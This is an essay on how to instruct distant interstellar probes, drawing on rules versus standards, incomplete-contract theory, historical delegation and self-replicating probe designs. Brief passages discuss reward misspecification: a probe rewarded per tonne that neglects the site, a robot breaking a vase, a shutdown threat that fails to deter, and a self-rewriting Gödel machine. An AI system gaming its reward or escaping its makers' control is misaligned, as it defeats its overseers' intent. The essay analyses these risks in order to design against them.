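People at home also have longer than the word "launch" suggests, since they can keep revising the instructions during the cruise.

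### Five ways to choose an asteroid

Suppose a probe at a star 100 light-years away needs 1,000 tonnes of iron to build a relay station, and its makers don't want it to wait 200 years for advice on where to dig. They could instruct it in at least five ways.

| Form | Instruction | What the probe works out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Mine the nearest asteroid that is over a kilometre wide and has signs of iron in its spectrum. | Which asteroid fits |
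| Branching plan | If a metal asteroid is within reach, mine it. If not, extract iron from a stony one. If that fails, try the smallest moon. | Which branch applies |
| Goal with constraints | Obtain 1,000 tonnes of iron for the least fuel, without touching any body that has liquid water. | Which asteroid to mine, and how |
| Permitted range with a default | Mine only asteroids of a tested composition that take more than four hours to rotate. If there are none, stay in orbit and report. | Whether conditions are within the range |
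| Broad standard | Choose as a responsible mining engineer would. | What "responsible" means here, and everything else |

Engineers can test the fixed rule thoroughly by running it on every known asteroid. But width and spectrum are only proxies for whether the probe can dig there safely. The nearest match might be a loose heap of rubble that breaks up under the drill, while a solid lump of metal 900 metres wide would fail the test.

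A branching plan can handle more situations, but it grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers. Its planners can merge most of these combinations because many lead to the same action, but they still have to think of the right questions.

If engineers give a probe a goal and constraints, they don't have to list its options in advance. Software can search for the acceptable option that uses the fewest resources, much as the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 worked out its own commands. A probe can make many unforeseen decisions this way without general intelligence. The danger is that the search gives no weight to anything its makers left out. If the asteroid that took the fewest resources to mine were also the last surviving piece of the material that formed the planets, the probe would grind it up for iron, and scientists at home would learn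 about it a century later.

Bounded autonomy means giving the probe a permitted range of conditions and a default action to take outside it. The makers don't need to know what lies outside the range, only what the probe should do there. The drawback is lost work, because the probe may sit for 200 years beside an asteroid it could have mined. The probe also has to recognize that it has left the range, and limits on composition and rotation won't alert it to a hazard that affects neither.

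Designers can settle more before launch by choosing less demanding manufacturing methods. Hein and Baxter point out that sintering, which fuses loose grains with heat, works on many kinds of ground, while each high-purity metal or alloy needs its own specialized process. Sintered parts may be weaker, so a relay station made mostly of sintered rock might have to be heavier, but the probe would have far less to decide about where to build it.

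The broad standard is the shortest instruction to write but the hardest to carry out, because the probe must understand mining, the mission and what its makers would regret. Step 4 therefore starts to look right here. However, the makers can reserve the standard for cases where the other forms of instruction work badly. For example, they could set a permitted range and let the probe use its judgment only within it.

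### What a rule costs

Lawmakers face a similar choice. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when it decides whether a particular driver's speed was reasonable.

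Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, even for cases that may never arise. Standards usually take more work to use, because each driver has to estimate what a court would accept, and the court has to consider the question again if there is a dispute. Kaplow argued that people are also more likely to do what the lawmaker wanted when they can find out more easily what a rule requires.

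The choice therefore depends partly on how often somebody will use the instruction. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time an agent applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s to apply. Over n uses, the rule is cheaper if

R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S)/(s − r).

If a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply, and a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten to apply, the rule takes less total time after 100 uses. A probe that will inspect 10,000 rocks should therefore have a rule for inspecting rocks. A rule that each probe will use only once can still be worth writing if 1,000 copies of the probe will carry it, so makers of replicating probes have more reason to settle questions in advance than makers of a single craft.

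This calculation treats an hour's work at home as equal to an hour's work on the probe, but work on the probe needs computers, power and cooling that must be launched. A standard leaves more of the thinking to be done on board, so a small probe is better suited to rules. Ignorance of the destination favours standards, or at least waiting to write the rules, because rule-writers who have never seen the planets will spend most of their effort on cases that never occur. Rules will take less work to write once the first survey reaches home.

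A legal standard also needs a court to apply it, and a probe has none nearby. A driver who misjudges what is reasonable may have to pay a fine, and other drivers can learn from the ruling. At 100 light-years, a verdict on the probe's choice of asteroid would arrive 200 years after the probe reported it. The verdict might help the next probe, but until it arrived, the first probe would have to rely on its own interpretation of "reasonable".

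Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separated the timing of a command from its level of detail. "Never mine anything" and a thousand-page mining code are both rules, because their writers settled the content beforehand. This exposes a gap in the usual case for step 3. Even if nobody can write a sufficiently detailed rule, the probe's makers could give it a crude one instead of relying on its judgment. A crude rule would forbid some harmless mining and permit some that they would regret. They might accept both errors on an asteroid, but not on a planet that could have life.

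### Why no contract covers every case

Economists study delegation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The ideal instruction would be a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such contracts are routinely impossible and argues that the same reasons apply to the reward functions engineers write for AI systems.

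Contracts can be incomplete because people cannot think of everything, and because the parties may sensibly decide to save themselves the effort of more thinking and drafting. Some conditions are also hard to write down, because nobody can describe them without ambiguity or a court could not verify them. Similarly, engineers may understand a goal but not know how to make an AI system learn it. Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

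People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may do better to sign a simple contract now and renegotiate, or to let a third party with better information fill the gaps. A probe's makers are planning to renegotiate if they send it to Proxima Centauri and wait for its first survey before deciding whether it may mine. They could also send a second machine to act as the third party, but they would have to instruct that machine too.

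Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's central example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A person hired on the same written terms would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

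These implied terms would be hard to list for the robot. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that a robust solution will instead need machines that can consult sources of norms outside their own reward functions, as people do.

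If they are right, this is a serious argument for step 4, because a probe that fills gaps as people do must understand a lot about people. But a robot told to stop at any unfamiliar object would also save the vase, without knowing what a vase is. It would fail in the medical case, where stopping does harm. For an asteroid miner with a secure orbit and plenty of power, stopping usually only delays the work. An uninhabited asteroid also has fewer valuable things to damage than a house does. The implied terms there mainly concern the scientific value of the site, possible contamination and the safety of other craft, and the makers have a fair chance of writing down rules for those.

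### Does a pre-trained probe score zero?

Hein and Baxter make a stronger claim than that contracts have gaps. They argue that a probe whose software finished its training before launch would become useless in surroundings unlike those it had trained for. They state this using a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, which they take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g, T)

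The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which takes the history of its actions, observations and rewards and produces its next action.
- μ is an environment, g is a goal and T is a period of time. The sum runs over all three.
- V is how fully the agent can expect to achieve that goal in that environment over that time, from 0 to 1.
- ν(μ) is the weight given to each environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight given to each goal within it.
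- Π is the agent's total score.

They then write ν<sub>solsys</sub> for the distribution of environments within the solar system, and sim for the similarity between two distributions, which is 1 when they are the same and less than 1 otherwise. They claim that as sim(ν, ν<sub>solsys</sub>) approaches 0, so does the score of a basic Explorer probe.

A simpler version makes the claim easier to test. Suppose the weights add up to 1, and let p be the share of the weight on environments that resemble the training conditions. If the probe averages A in those environments and B elsewhere, its score is pA + (1 − p)B. With A = 0.9, the results are:

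| Share of familiar environments | Score if B = 0 | Score if B = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 |

The score falls to zero only if B is zero. Hein and Baxter assume that B is close to zero, and their limit restates this assumption in symbols without adding evidence for it. They justify it by saying that a pre-trained network has "a limited ability to adapt", but a limited ability could mean a score of 0.4.

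Experience in the solar system suggests that B varies from task to task. Earth Observing-1's experimental detector picked out buildings that nobody had described to it. Perseverance's navigation software did poorly on featureless ground but stopped the rover safely. Hakuto-R's landing software encountered a cliff that its designers hadn't simulated and lost the spacecraft, so B was close to zero in that case.

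A separate problem is that the similarity function compares whole environments, even though each task depends on only a few of their features. Physics and chemistry are the same at every star. Once a probe has measured the mass of Proxima, it can calculate orbits there with the equations that work around the Sun. Iron has the same spectral lines and, at the same pressure, the same melting point. Software for tasks that depend on these facts could keep nearly all of its score in a planetary system laid out nothing like ours.

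A program that sorts rocks by colour might fail on a planet almost identical to Mars if the planet orbits a red dwarf, because the star's light is redder than the Sun's. Even on the Moon, one unfamiliar feature was enough to make Hakuto-R fail. A more useful formula would give each goal its own similarity score and count only the features that affect that goal. Navigation would score high at almost any star, while looking for signs of life might score very low, so a single score for the whole planetary system could not predict performance on both.

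Designers can also train the software on more than the solar system. Hein and Baxter begin by comparing the probe's surroundings with its "test data set" and then substitute the solar system for that data set. Later in the paper, they recommend simulated environments, including contests in which AI agents train against each other. They also expect astronomers to have studied the target closely before launch. A team could train the rock-sorting program on thousands of invented planets under light of every colour. This would raise its score for the differences the team thought to vary, but would do little for those it hadn't thought of.

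For open-ended science, Hein and Baxter suggest the Gödel machine, a design that could escape the Explorer's limits. This program rewrites part of itself when it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. They conclude that it would score at least as high as the Explorer, but the scores would be equal if the machine never found a useful proof. To prove anything about a new planet, it would also need assumptions about that planet, and wrong ones could lead it to a change that made things worse. The proofs would not fix an incomplete reward either. A Gödel machine rewarded only for moving boxes would look for better ways to move boxes. Hein and Baxter note that the machine could also rewrite its goals, and they regard the safety of doing so as an open question.

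### Jefferson's letter to Lewis

People instructed agents beyond their reach long before they built probes. In 1803 the United States sent Captain Meriwether Lewis to find a route to the Pacific. President Jefferson, in *Jefferson's Instructions for Meriwether Lewis*, used all five forms of advance decision in one letter:

- **Fixed rule:** Lewis was to measure latitude and longitude at river mouths, rapids and islands, and to make several copies of his notes, preferably one of them on birch paper, which resists damp.
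- **Branching plan:** If ships called at the Pacific coast, he was to send two men home by sea with a copy of the notes. If the journey back overland looked too dangerous, the whole party should sail. If they found no ship, they should walk.
- **Goal with constraints:** He was to find the most direct and practicable water route across the continent for trade, while treating the people he met in as friendly a way as their own conduct allowed.
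- **Permitted range with a default:** He could press on against individuals or small parties who tried to stop him. If a superior force was determined to stop him, he had to turn back.
- **Broad standard:** He was to decide for himself how much danger to risk, but to "err on the side of your safety", even if he brought back less information.

Jefferson explained that he left the last matter open because he could not foresee whether the people along the route would be hospitable or hostile, and so could not say exactly how far Lewis should persevere. This is the point made in step 3. But Jefferson still limited Lewis's discretion by giving him a standard to apply where foresight ran out and telling him to choose caution when in doubt. He reasoned that if the party died, its information would be lost too, whereas a party that came back would help the government plan a better attempt.

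Jefferson gave no directions for Lewis's movements inside the United States, because he could still write to him there as events unfolded. He also needed to be able to correct his own mistakes. In the letter, dated 20 June, he still described France as the sovereign of Louisiana. France had agreed seven weeks earlier to sell the territory to the United States, but the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Lewis heard about the sale before he started up the Missouri the following spring.

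In the letter, Jefferson also told Lewis to name a successor in writing in case he died, and to change the name if somebody else proved more suitable on the journey. A probe's designers similarly install a backup computer, but they normally have to choose it before they know how well it will perform.

### Servants with business of their own

Lewis had good reasons to want what Jefferson wanted, including his own survival. The English East India Company could rely less on its employees in Asia to share its goals. Its directors in London could not supervise trade as it happened because letters took months to arrive. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu, 2005) describes how employees used company resources to trade for themselves while also buying and selling for the company.

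Hejeebu argues that the company's contracts with its distant agents worked because it combined private trade with the threat of dismissal. An agent with a profitable business on the side had more to lose by being sacked, so the company got useful work from its agents by letting them pursue their own interests up to a point.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system and its designers have conflicting interests whenever the reward they gave it differs from what they want. The problem becomes worse when an agent has several tasks and only some are easy to measure. They cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who suggested paying teachers a fixed salary because a bonus for test scores would draw effort away from teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, a probe that is rewarded for every tonne of iron it mines, but is also supposed to preserve the site, might neglect the site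 to mine more iron. Its makers could stop the reward at 1,000 tonnes, so that it gains nothing by digging up a second asteroid.

The company's other remedy, dismissal, is harder to copy because it relies on the employee wanting to keep the job. The threat of shutdown would not deter a probe that places no value on staying in service, and an order to shut down might arrive too late to prevent the damage. The makers would have to get more of the reward right before launch, or limit the probe's permissions so that a wrong reward could do little damage.

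### Letters of last resort

The British government gives its submarine commanders written orders for a situation in which there may be no government left. Gower (2019), who commanded two submarines and later held a senior post in nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes the system in *United Kingdom*. Only the prime minister, or a deputy whom the prime minister has named for a crisis, can order a nuclear launch. Soon after taking office, each prime minister also writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine. Nobody else knows what the letters say, and the commanders are to open them only if an attack has destroyed the people and equipment needed to send an order.

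A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, because a signal could give away its position, so the commander cannot ask whether Britain is still there. Hearing nothing is weak evidence of disaster, since a broken receiver would also cause silence. The commander must therefore complete a long procedure before opening the letter. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2026), the most famous reported sign of disaster is the absence of BBC Radio 4 on long wave. A probe with orders for what to do if its home civilization died would need an equally careful test, including a way to rule out a fault in its own radio.

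The government has thus specified in great detail when the letter applies, but the order itself may be very short. A 2016 Guardian report quoted by tompashby (2026) listed four options: join the Americans if they are still there, go to Australia, retaliate, or "Use your own judgment". Forces News gives a slightly different list that includes not retaliating. The Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that it held no documents showing whether the reported options were correct.

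If the reports are right, a prime minister may leave the decision whether to launch to a naval officer, with no further guidance. This would be a striking use of a broad standard, especially as Gower says that British officers normally have no formal part in that decision. The submarines have no electronic locks that require an outside code, so the system depends on the crew following the procedure. No commander has had to act on a letter, so the arrangement shows what governments are willing to delegate but not how well it would work.

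The letters can also go out of date. When Tony Blair took office in 1997, one submarine had recently left with a letter from his predecessor, John Major, and nobody could replace it during the patrol, which Naval Gazing reports rather irritated Blair. A probe's makers could at least transmit new orders, but a probe 100 light-years away would follow the old ones until the new ones arrived a century later.

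### What human agents can show

Lewis, the company's servants and the submarine commanders were all human, and for most of this history nobody had anything else to send. Their principals were writing to capable people, so they left gaps that a capable person could fill. The cases are good evidence that human judgment is useful where instructions run out, but not that every gap needed a human mind. A satellite receiver could now take Lewis's measurements of latitude and longitude, but it could not decide how much danger his party should risk, which is the sort of decision that an advocate of step 4 has in mind.

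None of the three principals asked for superhuman judgment, which was not available to them. More capable servants would not necessarily have helped the East India Company. Its directors needed servants who would put the company's business first, and a cleverer trader with the same private interests might have cost them more money.

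## What would a probe have to work out in an unfamiliar planetary system?

Step 4 of the argument is that the decisions nobody can specify beforehand need general intelligence. Whether this is true depends on the mission, because a probe that flies past a planet has much less to work out than one that has to build a factory there. Hein and Baxter list the tasks for each of their four kinds of probe:

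| Probe | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Explorer | Recognize images and patterns in signals |
| Philosopher | The Explorer's tasks, plus devising and testing scientific hypotheses |
| Founder | The Philosopher's tasks, plus finding resources, designing, processing materials, building and checking the result |
| Ambassador | The Philosopher's tasks, plus translation and conversation |

The list doesn't show how hard each task is. "Devising a hypothesis" could mean guessing that a dark patch is lava or coming up with the theory of plate tectonics. Hein and Baxter also leave repairs off the list, and they give the tasks of finding resources and building only to the Founder, even though they expect some Philosophers to copy themselves.

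### Flying past and mapping

A fly-by probe like Daedalus has to find the planets, work out their orbits, and aim its cameras and smaller probes. NASA's *Space Exploration*, a chapter of the 1980 study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, lists what an approaching craft should measure, including each planet's size, mass, rotation and distance from its star. The probe can study these new planets with existing methods. For example, if a small moon orbits at distance a with period T, its planet's mass is 4π²a³/(GT²) at any star, where G is the gravitational constant. Scheduling software can plan the observations, as it would for the Proxima swarm.

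Ellery wrote in his 2023 slides that existing AI might plausibly be good enough for a fly-by. His later review makes an exception for a rapid fly-by without self-repair, but this would not cover Daedalus, which relied on its repair robots. In an example from the ship's designers, quoted by Centauri Dreams, the robots might mend a cracked strut with a plate that blocks their way to unreliable parts behind it. The computer had to foresee this and choose another route to the parts or another way to mend the crack. A bounded planner could do that if it had an accurate model of the ship, and the ship's makers know it far better than they know anything at the star. The task becomes much harder if damage has made the model wrong.

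A survey probe must also decide whether to enter orbit, where to land and which vehicle to use. The NASA team imagined a probe checking whether a surface was solid, liquid or gas, and then deciding whether it needed a vehicle that rolled, walked, hovered or floated. They thought engineers could probably automate this with small extensions of 1980 methods. The probe would choose from the vehicles it had brought, and if none suited the surface, it could stay in orbit and report.

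The team also described a way for a probe to find interesting places without identifying what they are. The probe maps several properties, such as temperature, slope and rock type, and marks an "edge" wherever one of them changes sharply. It then ranks places by how many kinds of edge they contain. The team expected this to pick out the crossing lines on Jupiter's moon Europa and the canyons of Mars. They wanted to test it first on worlds that people had already studied. The method would miss anything that did not show up in the measured properties, but a human geologist working from the same maps might miss it too.

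A bounded system could handle most of a fly-by or a survey because, even in a new planetary system, the probe would measure familiar quantities and choose from a short list of actions.

### Inventing a new explanation

The NASA team, which included Freitas, planned an automatic mission to Saturn's moon Titan as a rehearsal for interstellar exploration. They listed 12 functions for the craft. Ten were practical, such as navigating, budgeting power, fixing faults and handling samples. The other two were to generate and test hypotheses and to apply standards for accepting or rejecting them.

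The expert systems of the time could only sort data into categories that programmers had supplied. The team thought that some of these categories would probably be wrong or incomplete on another world, so a craft that relied on them might misunderstand what it found. They distinguished three kinds of reasoning:

- **Analytic inference** applies existing categories and laws to new data. The team thought this would probably be enough for reconnaissance.
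- **Inductive inference** generalizes from a sample to a whole class. This would extend the craft's work to exploration, provided that its basic models fitted the planet.
- **Abductive inference** replaces a theory that has failed. A craft would need it for intensive study, or for exploration if its basic models did not fit.

Suppose a probe's software assumes that bright patches near a planet's poles are water ice, and it finds one on airless ground at 150 °C. The team's account of abduction would go roughly like this:

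1. The probe notices that its theory predicts something false, since ice could not last there.
2. It lists the assumptions behind the prediction: the thermometer works, the patch is on the ground, and bright polar patches are ice.
3. It picks the assumption most likely to be wrong and tries a replacement, such as salt.
4. It works out what else should be true if the patch is salt, and checks.
5. If that fails, it tries replacing the other assumptions, and questions its most basic models last.

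A bounded system could do all of this if salt were in its library of possible materials. Hein and Baxter suggest a slightly more ambitious version, in which software makes new hypotheses by recombining and altering those in a library. The difficulty comes when the right explanation needs an idea that isn't in the library and that recombination wouldn't produce. The NASA team did not know whether engineers could reduce inventing a replacement theory to a series of steps.

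This is a strong argument for step 4, but it assumes that the probe must find the explanation itself. People at home could find it if the probe sent them the right measurements.

### Measuring everything and explaining it at home

An orbiter can take many measurements without a theory to explain them. The NASA team estimated that an orbiter might collect as much as 90 per cent of a mission's information about an unknown world.

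The radio link limits how much of this people would see. According to *Xenology*, Daedalus could send at most 864,000 bits per second to Earth, using a one-megawatt transmitter. That is about 75 billion bits a day, within the 10 to 100 billion that the NASA team expected their Titan craft to collect. A map of an Earth-sized planet in ten colours, with ten bits for each colour at each point, would take:

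| Detail of the map | At Daedalus's data rate | At Voyager 1's 160 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One point every 100 metres | 68 days | About 1,000 years |
| One point every 10 metres | 19 years | About 100,000 years |

A probe with a powerful transmitter could send home a good map of a whole planet for people to interpret. If its transmitter were weak, it would have to discard most of its data, choosing what to keep based on what people had thought important before they saw the planet.

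Hein and Baxter suggest that a probe could instead build a simulation of the planet and transmit that, so that people at home could experiment on it. This might take far less data, but if the probe had misunderstood the planet, experiments on the simulation could give wrong results. People would therefore want some of the original measurements to check the simulation against.

The NASA team wanted the interpretation done on board mainly to save time, staff and money. They noted that NASA launched its first reconnaissance craft to Mars in 1964 but did not launch a Viking lander until 1975, because people had to study the results of one mission before designing the next. A probe at Proxima that sent its maps home and waited for a landing site would lose eight and a half years, plus the time people took to decide, which is not especially slow by the standards of Mars exploration in the 1960s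 and 1970s.

*Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a later chapter of the NASA study, describes a choice that a craft would face early on. It could keep to remote sensing from orbit, which is safe but would not meet every scientific aim, or send a component into the atmosphere and risk losing it. People on Earth could also make that choice, as long as the orbiter could wait for their decision.

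Interpreting results on Earth works badly for a long series of experiments in which each result determines what to try next. Twenty such experiments would involve 170 years of waiting at Proxima and 4,000 years at a star 100 light-years away, while a capable scientist on board might finish them in a few months. Open-ended science is therefore a good reason to want general intelligence on the probe, especially at greater distances. But a slower mission could still find the same answers if the probe and the thing it is studying last long enough.

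### Building and copying

In Freitas's design, a probe needs a giant planet for fuel and a nearby moon for everything else. It lands a 443-tonne package on the moon, whose robots build a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years. There are 13 kinds of robot, each with a limited job such as digging, refining or assembling. Freitas calls the miners "semi-intelligent", but they search only for surface ore and local deposits, and satellites do most of the prospecting.

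*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) also describes a replicating probe as a collection of machines that can replicate together, unlike a bacterium, which does everything itself. Dividing the work makes it more plausible that bounded systems could do each job. The machines still need a coordinator, and Freitas assigns that role to the package's own computer. Hein and Baxter note that he did not describe the AI this would require.

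Much of the coordination is scheduling and accounting. The harder decisions arise if the moon is not what the designers expected. Freitas assumes that the probe can find a moon about 100 kilometres across with the composition of an average asteroid. He estimated part of the ship's needs from the materials consumed by the whole United States economy, so his list of required elements has more than 80 entries. Molybdenum alone accounts for about two-thirds of the ore the factory must process, 2,540 of 3,860 kilograms a second.

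If the moon had only half as much molybdenum as Freitas assumed, the factory would have to process 66 per cent more ore. At the same rate, it would take about 830 years to build the ship instead of 500. The probe could accept the delay, look for a better moon, or redesign the ship to use a different metal. Ordinary software could compare the delay with what moving would require. The redesign would need real engineering, since a new metal could change the ship's weight, strength and resistance to heat, and every later copy would repeat any mistake.

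Designers could make this decision easier by testing several versions of the ship before launch and letting the probe choose among them. They could also design the ship to need fewer materials. Ellery thinks about ten basic materials could supply every subsystem of a robotic spacecraft. If he is right, the probe would have far fewer ores to find and processes to manage. At a fairly near star, people at home could do the redesign while construction continued.

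Borgue and Hein's *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a probe that copies only part of itself. Such a probe has to bring the remaining parts from home. If those include its computer chips, it never has to work out how to make a chip on an alien moon. It also has to stop copying itself when the chips run out, which would reassure people who worry about replicators getting out of control.

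Armstrong and Sandberg, in their 2013 study of how quickly a civilization could spread between galaxies, assume that any task people can perform can be automated. This leaves open whether one general mind or thousands of narrow programs would perform the tasks. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and the manufacturing may be harder than the decisions.

A mission to found a human colony makes a much stronger case for step 4. Hein and Baxter argue that complex systems such as habitats produce unexpected problems that require improvisation and creativity. In some proposals, the probe would also grow people from embryos or stored genetic data and raise the first generation without any adults. One proposal suggested that androids running expert systems with good language skills would be enough, which Hein and Baxter call perhaps optimistic. A child needs comfort, teaching,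 discipline and medical care, often in combinations that nobody has planned for, and it is hard to see how a collection of narrow systems could raise one well. Advice from Earth would arrive eight and a half years after the probe requested it, too late to help.

### Ellery's reasons for near-human ability

Ellery argues that a probe will need near-human ability at its destination mainly because it will have little data to learn from, must repair itself, and will face unknown surroundings. Universe Today reports that he also thinks today's AI could not meet these demands, though some of his criticisms of it hold up better than others.

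He says that neural networks cannot learn from single examples and need large sets of training data, which will be scarce at another star. This is still largely true of networks trained from scratch, but a large general-purpose model can now often learn a new category from one or two examples without retraining. It can do this partly because it has already learned from an enormous amount of material about Earth, and nobody has been able to test how well this ability would carry over to an alien planet.

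His complaint that current AI consists of "narrow specialist capabilities" is out of date. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and plan a rover's route across Mars. He also claims in his slides that the networks commonly used to recognize images had not improved significantly in 25 years, which was already wrong in 2023.

He is still right that neural networks are opaque. Researchers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so a probe's makers could not check its reasoning as they would check an ordinary program. The networks also still make some visual mistakes that a person would easily avoid, which matters a great deal for a probe that has to recognize rocks.

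Ellery adds that problems grow exponentially with the number of variables in the real environment. This is true, but people face the same growth and cope by ignoring most of the variables. The designers of a bounded system can do the same by limiting its tasks.

His argument from self-repair is more persuasive. He thinks a starship cannot carry a spare for every part, so it needs a workshop that can make any part from a small stock of materials. No known method can quickly find the best schedule for that work in every case, but the ship only needs a good one, which narrow planning software can usually find. He also calls the inside of the ship a structured environment, which suits bounded systems.

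Diagnosing faults is harder to automate. According to Ellery's slides, released software averages 11 errors per 1,000 lines, which space agencies reduce to 0.11 by careful checking. Even at that rate, a probe with a million lines of code would launch with about 110 undetected errors. Some hardware faults are easier to work around. The Planetary Report describes research showing that if a wind sensor failed on NASA's InSight Mars lander, AI could reduce the effect on the mission's data. This requires a model of how the instruments relate to one another, but not general intelligence.

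A general AI might not be available to help with repairs during the cruise. Hein and Baxter's design for a probe with as much computing power as a human brain needs 100 tonnes of solar cells and 100 tonnes of radiators to shed heat. The solar cells need light from the target star, so Hein and Baxter expect the AI to be switched off between the stars. Simpler systems would have to maintain the probe for decades, unless it carried another large source of power.

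### How plants and microbes manage

Bacteria copy themselves without a general mind, and plants and microbes settle new islands without one. Ellery himself mentions a worm that adapts its behaviour with only a few hundred neurons. Perhaps a replicating probe could also manage without a general mind.

A probe would have to make most of its own materials, whereas a seed that lands on a new island finds air, water and sunlight much like those its parents had. A bacterium in warm broth has a similarly easy start, and Freitas points out that people, too, can reproduce only in surroundings that act as a "stockroom" of suitable chemicals.

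Organisms also succeed despite enormous losses. A tree may drop millions of seeds in its life, yet in a stable forest only one of them, on average, grows up to replace it. Probes could not sustain losses on that scale, but they could still spread if most of them failed. If each factory sends out m probes, and each probe has a chance p of founding another factory, the number of factories grows, on average, when mp is greater than 1. If Freitas's factory worked for 5,000 years and launched a ship every 500, it would send out ten. The probes could then keep spreading if slightly more than one in ten succeeded.

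With one success in five, the number of factories would double on average in each generation. The whole line might still die out through early bad luck. The chance of this, q, for a line that starts with one factory is the smallest solution of

q = (1 − p + pq)<sup>m</sup>,

which is about 16 per cent when p is 0.2 and m is 10. The makers could reduce it by founding several factories at the start. The calculation treats each failure as independent, though, and a planetary system of a kind that defeats one probe will probably defeat every other probe with the same design.

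Living things get past such obstacles by evolving. Copying errors make some offspring different, and the few that suit the new conditions survive. A probe's makers could let their probes evolve in the same way, but they would give up control over what the probes became. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) discusses mutated probes that stop exploring and prey on the others, but argues that they would have trouble catching anything, since their prey would travel just as fast and keep spreading out.

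The same paper points out that evolution has no foresight, whereas replicating probes would have careful designers. These designers could have each copy checked against the original plans and prevent nearly all mutations. But the probes would then lose the means organisms use to adapt to unfamiliar places. The designers would have to replace it with onboard learning, new instructions from home, or a design that works in a wide range of places. Of these, only onboard learning might require general intelligence. The comparison with biology is therefore little help in working out how probes could copy themselves reliably in new places while staying under their makers' control.

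### Many simple probes or one capable probe

Ellery's standard for onboard intelligence depends partly on the kind of ship he has in mind. In his slides, he says that sending millions of tiny, cheap spacecraft and accepting that most may fail "makes sense for today", but he then assumes an expensive ship with many instruments, more like Daedalus. Such a ship has to solve its own problems because so much depends on it, whereas makers can let a one-gram probe fail if thousands more are following.

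If each probe had a 1 per cent chance of success, sending 300 would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But if there were a 20 per cent chance that a design flaw would stop them all, no number of probes could raise the chance of success above 80 per cent. The makers could send several designs, which would cost more to develop but would be less likely to share a flaw.

Many simple probes work well in place of a capable one for observing, but poorly for building or carrying out long experiments. A thousand tiny fly-by craft could photograph a planet from a thousand angles, but none of them could stop to drill into it.

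They can also make a later probe's job less unfamiliar. Suppose people launch a fly-by swarm at 0.2c and a survey probe at 0.1c on the same day, towards a star D light-years away. The swarm arrives after 5D years, and its pictures reach home after 6D years. The survey probe arrives after 10D years, so new instructions must leave home by year 9D to reach it by then. That gives people 3D years to study the pictures and rewrite the survey probe's software, which is nearly 13 years for Proxima and 300 years for a star 100 light-years away.

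People on Earth could not change the probe's hardware. If the pictures showed that it needed a boat but carried only a rover, they would have to launch another probe. For Proxima, a second survey probe launched as soon as the pictures arrived would get there 68 years after the swarm set out, or 25.5 years after the first survey probe. A general mind on board the first probe might save those 25.5 years by designing and building a boat there, but only if the probe also carried a workshop that could make one.

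## What should a probe do about alien life or another civilization?

Bringing a rover to a planet where it needs a boat would set a probe's makers back a few decades, but carrying Earth bacteria into an alien ocean or provoking a powerful civilization could do irreversible harm. Encounters with alien life or another civilization seem to call for exceptional judgment more than any other situation a probe might meet. They are rare, so nobody has practised for them, and handling them well depends on what people value as well as on the facts.

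### Keeping off worlds that might have life

Space agencies already have rules to avoid contaminating other worlds. The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR, 2026) publishes them as a voluntary standard to help states comply with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Haqq-Misra (2023) argues in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the treaty also covers other planetary systems, although COSPAR wrote its detailed rules for the Solar System.

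COSPAR's rule for icy moons and dwarf planets requires strict controls unless the mission team shows that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching a place warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years. No known Earth organism can multiply below that temperature. Scientists calculated that debris on Jupiter's moon Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to reach such a place, which supported lighter controls for a European mission there.

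COSPAR also requires caution when there is doubt about samples brought back from icy worlds and small bodies. It lists six reasons why a sample might be harmless, for example that the body has never had liquid water. The team must keep the sample sealed unless the evidence supports at least one of these reasons, and an answer of "uncertain" counts as "no".

A probe's makers could use the same approach in its standing orders, without giving it any ability to recognize life:

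1. Land on or mine only the kinds of body on a list, such as dry, airless asteroids.
2. Treat every other body as closed, even if the instruments find no life there.
3. Send measurements of the closed bodies home, and open one only when people at home agree.

COSPAR already puts some asteroids in its least restrictive category because they are of no direct interest for studying the origin of life. The −28 °C limit would be less useful in these orders because it helps in judging whether bacteria from Earth could spread, and native life might be able to live in colder places.

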